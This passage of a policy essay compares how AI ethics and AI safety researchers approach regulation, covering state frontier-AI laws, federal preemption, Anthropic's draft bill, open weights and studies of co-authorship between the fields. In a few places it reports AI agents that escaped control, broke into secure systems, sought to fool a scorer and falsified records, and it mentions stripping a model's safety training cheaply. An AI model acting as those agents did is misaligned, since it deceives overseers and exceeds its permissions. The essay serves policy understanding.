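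Both groups want companies to disclose more, though often about different things. Near-term researchers want to know what data a model was trained on and whether an image or video is synthetic, while long-term researchers want to know what dangerous abilities a model has and what went wrong in tests. Disclosure might help a parent choose a chatbot, but it would help contain an escaping model only if someone with the power to act read the reports in time.

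Capability thresholds come mainly from the long-term group. Laws often use the amount of computing in training as a substitute for ability. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training data. With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, C is about 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's law. A developer can calculate this before training begins. The weakness is that methods improve. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match that model two years later with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold.

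A law can instead name the dangerous abilities. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence defines it partly by a system's ability to speed up AI research, enter secure systems without permission and keep running when people try to shut it down. The July agents had already entered secure systems without permission, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how many of the criteria a model had to meet. Crowell & Moring say the bill would also pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. These measures would not affect ordinary chatbots that talk to teenagers.

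International agreements matter most for an escaped model, which could attack computers in any country, whereas a state can protect its own teenagers from chatbots without one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, and Amodei have both called for an agreement between the United States and China. Near-term researchers also take part in international debates. Kak, for example, spoke on AI governance at the UN General Assembly in 2025.

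### Competition, work and data

The groups' best-known proposals on competition law conflict. Khan wants lawmakers to consider breaking up the AI giants, because a company that controls a technology, its inputs and its distribution has conflicts of interest. The AI Now Institute also campaigns for fairer competition. Amodei wants an exemption from competition law so that rivals can agree to slow down. Khan objects that this would let the companies regulate themselves.

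The conflict is partly avoidable. Separating Google's cloud business from Google DeepMind would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, whereas dividing one frontier developer into two would add a competitor to the race, which long-term researchers have reason to fear. A government could also supervise an agreement between companies to slow down and limit it to safety, though it would have to watch for them using their meetings to fix prices.

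Labour and data rights would do little directly in either test case. The main exception is whistleblower protection, since an employee may be the first to know that a teen filter doesn't work or that an agent has escaped. Consent and payment for training data would help writers and artists, and better pay and working conditions would help the people who label data. The two cases understate what near-term researchers want, because many of the people they defend are harmed before anyone uses a model or it escapes.

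| Remedy | Main backers | Chatbot harms a teenager | Model escapes control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Both groups | Yes, afterwards | Yes, if anyone can pay for the damage |
| Competition law | Near-term (break-ups), long-term (exemption) | Weakly, through safer rivals | Only if rivals may agree to slow down |
| Labour and data rights | Near-term | Only through whistleblowers | Only through whistleblowers |
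| Transparency | Both groups | Partly | Partly |
| Independent audits | Both groups | Only if auditors test for it | Yes |
| Licensing | Both groups | Only if the licence covers it | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | Long-term | No | Yes |
| International agreements | Mostly long-term | Hardly | Yes |

### What three states now require

California first tried a stronger law, SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then based a milder bill on an expert report that emphasised transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, supported the new bill. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's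 AI law* quotes the company as saying that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

That bill, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report how they assessed each new model for catastrophic risk, and send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

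SB 53's duty to follow the framework makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, but the company still writes the framework and can weaken it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. BillTrack50 gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to have these duties.

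SB 53 does almost nothing to stop chatbots from contributing to teenagers' suicides. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of more than 50 teenagers in separate conversations, the deaths could fall outside this definition because they would not be a single incident.

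It is doubtful that the law would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack either. Companies must report a loss of control within 15 days, but only if it causes death or injury, and the July agents hurt nobody. They also did far less than $1 billion of damage. The only other clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents looked for ways to fool OpenAI's scorer and experimented with falsifying records, so lawyers could argue either way. Because the law might not cover the most famous escape so far, long-term researchers still have a good deal to ask for.

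New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

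Long-term researchers have got a fair part of what they wanted on disclosure and, in Illinois, on audits, but they have not got licensing or a regulator that must approve models before release. Near-term researchers have got less from these three laws. SB 53 requires developers to state each model's intended uses, which goes a small way towards addressing Timnit Gebru's complaint about machines without a defined purpose, though a company might comply by writing "general assistance". The law also sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing service that could make researchers less dependent on the large companies. SB 53's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action (California Legislature, 2025).

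States have dealt with present harms mostly in other laws, and those have proved vulnerable. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

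### The campaign against federal limits on state laws

These laws would matter much less if the federal government overrode them, and it has tried several times. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Kak testified against the ban on behalf of the AI Now Institute, and safety groups including Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. A second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed.

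President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. EPIC argues that neither the president nor a federal agency has the authority to cancel state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

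In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft bill that contained the six-monthly audits. In exchange, the bill would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies develop AI, but not laws on how people use it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO among the critics of this provision. The Alliance for Secure AI wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed.

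Under the draft's line between development and use, states would still have protected the teenager, and the federal government would have dealt with the escaped model. Near-term researchers would have lost state protections too, because many of the choices they object to are development choices. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and parts of its law on marking AI-generated content. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for both kinds of rule in 2023.

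Industry groups want one national standard. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association pointed to state laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. He also said inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The first complaint is fair, but the second is weak against the three frontier laws because their main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said at the same event that three years is a very long time in AI.

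The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", and it would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the revised version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to this version.

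Someone would still have to decide which law is stronger. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stronger than a 15-day one, but it is hard to rank a state law with short deadlines and small fines against a federal law with long deadlines and large fines. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto, so any federal law will probably need Republican votes or Trump's signature.

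### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine frontier developers and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could stop the model.

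The damage from the 2026 incidents would not have been enough to meet that standard. The government would have had to convince a judge that the Hugging Face attack was about to lead to something far worse, probably with evidence that OpenAI held.

The angriest critics were people who share Anthropic's fear of catastrophe. Mowshowitz collects their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin thought the draft bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. He read one provision as stopping states from suspending a model even to protect their citizens from an imminent catastrophe. He also objected that the bill would require the judge to consider a suspension's harm to the developer but not harm to the public. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, pointed out that in its June proposals Anthropic opposed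 overriding state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures it had proposed. He considered the draft weaker than those proposals and, in places, than existing state law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He credited Anthropic with proposing more than its competitors had, and preferred the draft's rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he was surprised that evaluators would not need a government licence. He expected that, without licensing, they would compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A careful developer might still hire a strict evaluator, but its competitors would not have to.

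Bullock also gave the best defence of the weak shutdown power: a president could abuse a stronger one against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against such abuse, but a law could do that without setting such a high threshold for danger or removing the states' powers.

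Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said that states could still protect children and whistleblowers and that their courts could hear ordinary liability claims. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz calls that better than nothing but unacceptable, because the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic says should come first.

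Near-term researchers have different reasons to be dissatisfied. The draft adds no federal protection for the teenager, leaving that to the states, and its evaluators would look only for catastrophic dangers.

### Openly released weights

The hardest disagreement is over whether the law should let developers publish the weights of their strongest models, which would let anyone run and alter them. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* quotes Ellen Goodman, a Rutgers law professor, as saying that "no one knows how to deal with" such models once they have spread.

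People who mainly fear corporate power see publishing models as one of the few checks on companies that doesn't depend on their goodwill. Outside researchers can examine a published model without asking its maker. Small developers, such as those building tools for Ghanaian or Ethiopian languages, can adapt it for their users, and no supplier can later raise the price or withdraw it.

Near-term researchers disagree about whether publishing model weights would spread power. In a 2024 *Nature* article, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that "open" AI does little by itself to spread power, because the largest companies still control the computing power, data and routes to customers. On this view, publishing weights is a poor substitute for competition law.

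Long-term researchers object to publishing model weights mainly because nobody can take them back. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 and kept its general abilities. That model was too weak to do great harm, but the same method could remove the safeguards from a more dangerous one. A company that discovers a serious danger in a model it runs on its own computers can switch the model off, but if it has published the weights, it can only warn people.

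Publishing a model's weights also changes the two test cases. If a small company builds a companion app on a published model and the app encourages a teenager's suicide, his family can sue the app's maker, but that company may have no money or be abroad. The model's developer may never have known that the app existed. If a published model starts copying itself between computers, its developer cannot shut down the copies. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and a developer that had published its weights could hardly comply. Depending on its final wording, the act could therefore implicitly forbid open release of the models it covers.

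In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tried to narrow the argument by proposing to judge a published model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. For example, publishing a model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if library books already explain it. They found that much of the research on misuse had not made this comparison.

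Judging a new model's risk against what is already available can understate the total risk, because each published model raises the baseline for the next. Ten releases could each add a small risk and together add a large one. SB 53 partly avoids this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the broadly trained kind of model behind today's chatbots. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one. SB 53 also treats publishing a frontier model as deploying it, so the developer has to report on the model but does not need permission to publish it.

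A technical compromise may be possible for some dangers. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, it could still use dangerous information that someone included in a prompt, and the method would be hard to apply to hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

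A legal compromise would allow open release of models below some threshold of danger and require a licence above it. Long-term researchers can defend this by pointing out that a government can permit publication later but can never undo it. Those who fear monopoly can reply that concentrated power may also be hard to undo, since a few companies that control the strongest models for a decade could use their wealth and influence to keep the rules that protect them.

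## How far the two groups work together

Near-term and long-term researchers have been on the same side in several recent campaigns. People from both groups opposed OpenAI's restructuring and the federal attempts to limit state AI laws, though the groups had split over the 2023 pause letter. But a campaign unites people around one demand for a few months, and the groups have a reputation for cooperating poorly in their ordinary work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) recalls a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety. Aaronson said he had once assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this was exaggerated but truer than he would like.

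Two studies have since tried to measure the gap by examining research papers. Both sort papers into "ethics" and "safety" by subject or source, so the categories match the near-term and long-term groups only roughly. A paper on making an image classifier work in bad weather can count as safety even if its author never thinks about human extinction.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that only 609 of 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields. They classed these papers as mixed and the rest as pure safety or pure ethics. To select the 6,442, they searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") and 102 ethics keywords (such as "racial bias"). They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones.

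They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same group, a measure known as homophily. They also give separate homophily figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

Roytburg and Miller don't give the homophily that chance alone would produce, but it is possible to estimate it. Their three figures fit together if the calculation covers only two kinds of author. For every 100 links between the groups, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

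(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the expected share of collaborations within the same group would be s² + e², where s and e are the safety and ethics groups' shares of the authors. With 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, this is 0.55² + 0.45², or about 50%. So researchers write within their own group far more often than chance would predict. Roytburg and Miller reached the same conclusion by shuffling the authors' labels at random, which almost never produced a share as high as the observed one.

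The paper calls the result "deeply insular", but of the 4,564 people in its network, all with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, 27% pure safety and 22% pure ethics. The 83.1% therefore seems either to leave out the mixed authors, who are the largest group, or to assign each of them to a side. Someone who has written one paper on racial bias and another on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, doesn't clearly belong to either camp.

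The keyword method may also exaggerate how many authors are mixed. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "AI transparency", while the ethics list includes "transparency" and "AI governance". A fairness paper that describes the validation of a method therefore matches a safety keyword, and the more papers people write, the more likely they are to use a word from each list. In a trial on 225 hand-sorted papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the remaining papers were still classified as safety or ethics by keyword. The study therefore can't distinguish people who work in both fields from people who work in one and use some of the other's vocabulary.

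Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results behind this figure are for authors, not papers, and are based on chains of co-authorship. If Ana in safety has written with Ben, and Ben has written with Chloe in ethics, the shortest chain between Ana and Chloe runs through Ben. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics.

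The figure was still 86.4% after Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so most of the concentration is an ordinary feature of research networks, in which a few prolific people know nearly everyone. Removing the 400 best-connected authors gave better evidence that the connection between the fields is fragile. Homophily, the share of links that stay within a group, rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share that crossed between the groups fell by almost half.

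The distances between authors also fit poorly with the idea of two separate camps. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of possible safety-ethics author pairs, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. The safety authors look like a fairly close community, with 23.6% of their pairs connected this way, while the ethics authors look scattered, with only 15.0%. Two ethics authors are therefore slightly less likely to be connected than an ethics author and a safety author.

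Roytburg and Miller suspect that two arguments keep the fields apart. One is the distraction argument, and the other, which they call the scoping argument, is an engineer's complaint that near-term researchers' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. Co-authorship data can't show whether either argument causes the separation. People often write papers with colleagues from their own department, so universities and funders that specialise in one field could produce much the same pattern without any hostility between the fields.

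### How often papers address the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers to examine what researchers write about each other's work. The 1,775 ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, the field's two largest conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measured how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions, or with the tension between the fields. Integration measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high and lower scores as low, so each paper fell into one of four modes. They left out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

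| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Total papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement: leaving the other field's concerns alone | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: including both fields' concerns without examining how they conflict | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging: working on a shared problem while stating the disagreements | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
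| Radical confrontation: trying to discredit the other field | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, which is good evidence that researchers rarely take up the other field's concerns. It does not show that they refuse to, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. A low score shows only that a paper contains little or nothing about the other field. A study of how well speech software understands Scottish accents would count as disengaged, though it has no obvious reason to discuss superintelligence.

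Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. The numbers are small, though, at 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. Safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist with the other field or bridge the two, partly because they mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety. Among papers that mention the other field, bridging is about equally common, at 4.8% for ethics and 5.4% for safety, but ethics papers are still more likely to be confrontational.

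The distraction argument is a likely reason for the gap. It gives near-term researchers something to attack, while long-term researchers can add bias to a list of problems without disputing anything. The long-term researchers' approach is more polite, but it may not help much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that coexistence can let people invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities.

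To look for common ground, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second OpenAI model to identify themes in the 163 papers that were not disengaged. Between 13% and 16% of the papers in each mode discussed competition between developers. These papers largely agreed that competition undermines safety precautions, and disagreed mainly about whether promises to cooperate could be credible and enforceable.

Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the fields and in 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers, but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that tried to bridge them. Some of the ethics researchers most hostile to the safety field are therefore working on the same problem as some of the safety researchers most interested in cooperating.

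Researchers in the two fields hardly engage with each other at all on engineering. A fifth of the disengaged papers covered resistance to attacks, but none of the bridging or confrontational ones did. This matters because one field's safeguard can cause the harm that the other field studies. For example, Laura Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic language had also biased models against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have considered such a method a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers from both fields to study these conflicts and find out who bears the harm.

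The counts depend heavily on a language model's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. After they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they were persuaded, agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are not an independent check, because the model's explanations had influenced the revised scores.

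The 272 papers included a random sample of only 100 that the model had classed as disengaged. If 1% of all the papers in that class belonged in another mode, about 34 would be misclassified, more than the total number of confrontational papers. Yet a random sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time. An error of this size would not change the broad finding that engagement is rare, but it might change the comparisons between the small groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also did not check the themes against an independent human reading.

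Research papers show only part of the relationship between the two groups. The study leaves out social media and the online forums where many long-term researchers publish, so it probably misses much of the open hostility. It also leaves out the joint letters and testimony in which the groups have cooperated.

### Agreeing without sharing reasons

Proposals to reconcile the groups predate most of the companies' current products. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were arguing about the wrong thing. He wanted both to join a single faction focused on AI's effects on society, which would oppose researchers who develop AI mainly because it is intellectually interesting.

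*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) gives each group a self-interested reason to read the other's work. Long-term researchers should care about the policies, research directions and partnerships established now, because these could affect how society handles much stronger AI later. Near-term researchers could use the long-term group's forecasting and contingency planning. For instance, a near-term researcher who studies hiring software might want to know whether employers will soon let an AI agent make the whole decision.

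This argument works only if the two kinds of problem are connected. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a form of cooperation that doesn't require the two groups to agree even on that. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had used it in constitutional law for judges who agree on a ruling but not on the theory behind it. Stix and Maas think such an agreement is suitable only when people can't settle the underlying dispute in the time they have and share a practical problem that needs urgent attention.

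Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions that preceded it, recalled people saying that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Such agreements can be harder to maintain when they are made binding. When governments turned the declaration into treaties in 1966, they needed one for civil and political rights and another for economic, social and cultural rights, which the United States has still not ratified.

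An agreement about AI audits could run into similar trouble. Suppose a legislature is considering making developers admit outside auditors. A near-term researcher expects the auditors to find discrimination, and a long-term researcher expects them to find models that deceive their testers. Both can support a right of access without deciding which danger is worse. But the law also has to specify what the auditors look for, and the researchers' reasons for wanting audits affect that choice. Near-term researchers who supported audits in general could end up helping to pass a law like the June 2026 draft, which did little for the people they defend.

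Stix and Maas also argue from history that divided experts lose influence. They think a bitter public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over what nanotechnology could do reduced the field to a caricature and wasted a chance to influence policy. They contrast this with two successes. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on standards for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences helped to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them.

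Those two successes are encouraging, but the experts involved had more in common than AI's critics do. The scientists at Asilomar were mostly setting rules for their own field's experiments, and the opponents of missile defence stayed in close agreement about their policy goals. Neither group had to cooperate with people who considered its main fear a fantasy. The nanotechnology dispute is a closer parallel, because it too was about whether a feared or promised machine was possible.

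An alliance can also hide a conflict that its members need to have. Long-term researchers sometimes call such a group a "conflationary alliance", AI researcher Andrew Critch's term for a group that holds together because its members use the same word for different things. "AI safety" could easily become such a word. If both groups demanded more government money for AI safety and got it, they would then discover that one wanted to spend it on studying discrimination and the other on preventing AI takeover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation, but they also warn that efforts to bridge the fields could produce a false consensus. They argue that some disagreements are about values and should remain.

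The 2023 pause letter combined its recommendations with a detailed account of AI's dangers, so Timnit Gebru and her co-authors could not support the ones they liked without also endorsing that account. The campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring partly avoided this problem because each began with its own appeal and its own reasons.

### A big tent or a small one

In a 2026 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who belong to neither group, discussed who should be in the AI safety movement. It could include anyone with serious worries about AI, or only people who fear that superintelligence could end humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor would fit only the broader definition. They had rejected both utopian and dystopian visions of superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

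In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call warnings of extinction counterproductive as well as wrong, but they agree with long-term researchers that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and they credit effective altruists for saying so. A 2019 report, published just before Covid, estimated that preparing properly for a pandemic would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them.

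Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because its specialists do not usually model catastrophic failures. They consider Dario Amodei's fear that a group of agents could take over the internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying. They also take seriously the slow damage that Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, such as chatbots weakening journalism by drawing readers away from news sites.

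Some near-term researchers disagree with long-term researchers about what causes AI's dangers and how to address them. They think AI amplifies dangers that society already faces, so it is a mistake to treat a problem such as engineered diseases mainly as an AI alignment problem. Better disease surveillance, for example, would help whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot. A long-term researcher could support such measures and still think them inadequate, because defences designed for human attackers might fail against a superintelligence.

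Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 produced only a few headlines, while Jacob Coxon's prediction of extinction reached a vast audience. Even so, they point out, only about 0.5% of Americans in Gallup's polls name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem, although people may say they worry about AI when asked.

Long-term researchers can partly answer this with polling by David Shor, which Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. In one week after Coxon resigned, the importance voters attached to AI rose as much as it had in the whole previous year. AI then ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Gallup asks people for the single most important problem, while Shor ranks a list of issues, so both results can be right. AI remained a fairly minor issue, but the warning of extinction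 seems to have made more voters care about it than the earlier hacking did.

The same polling also supports a broad coalition. In it, 80% of voters thought widespread job losses from AI at least somewhat likely within ten years, while 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. A movement that talked only about extinction would neglect the more common worry. Researchers' opinions are similar. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, well above the share who gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the warnings are sincere, and also thinks they are well founded.

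Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement may need a broader base to get what it wants. It describes a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Some long-term researchers fear that newcomers with other priorities would push extinction off the agenda. They have some reason to, since people who joined over electricity bills or lost jobs might leave once a company had dealt with those problems.

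Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* compares AI's critics with the climate movement, whose many factions disagree about methods but share the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. Striking Hollywood writers, residents who oppose a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence have no such common goal. One interviewee thought regular meetings might help the groups find a shared goal, but many people doubted this would work.

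How broad a coalition should be probably depends on what it demands. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for the Breakthrough Journal by longstanding supporters of technological progress, expresses distrust of extinction estimates. But it also calls on developers and governments to deal with the risk that criminals and states will misuse AI. People with these views could join a campaign for stronger cyber defences but oppose one for a slowdown. Near-term researchers might do the same, for quite different reasons.

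### A shared association

Some researchers have tried to bring both groups into one institution, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as a recent attempt to form a mixed community. Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper to its members and praised its purpose, but observed that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. If the two groups attend the same conference but keep to separate tracks, they are coexisting, in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sense, and have not yet begun to bridge the divide between them.

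Roytburg and Miller suggest conference tracks that accept only papers written jointly by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both fields. This would add links to a network like theirs but might not increase understanding, since coauthors can write their sections separately. Their proposal for shared tests is more demanding. A model would have to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and also treat different groups of people fairly. If a stronger filter blocked more dangerous requests but also refused more harmless questions from speakers of a minority dialect, the researchers would have to decide together how much of one failure to accept to reduce the other.
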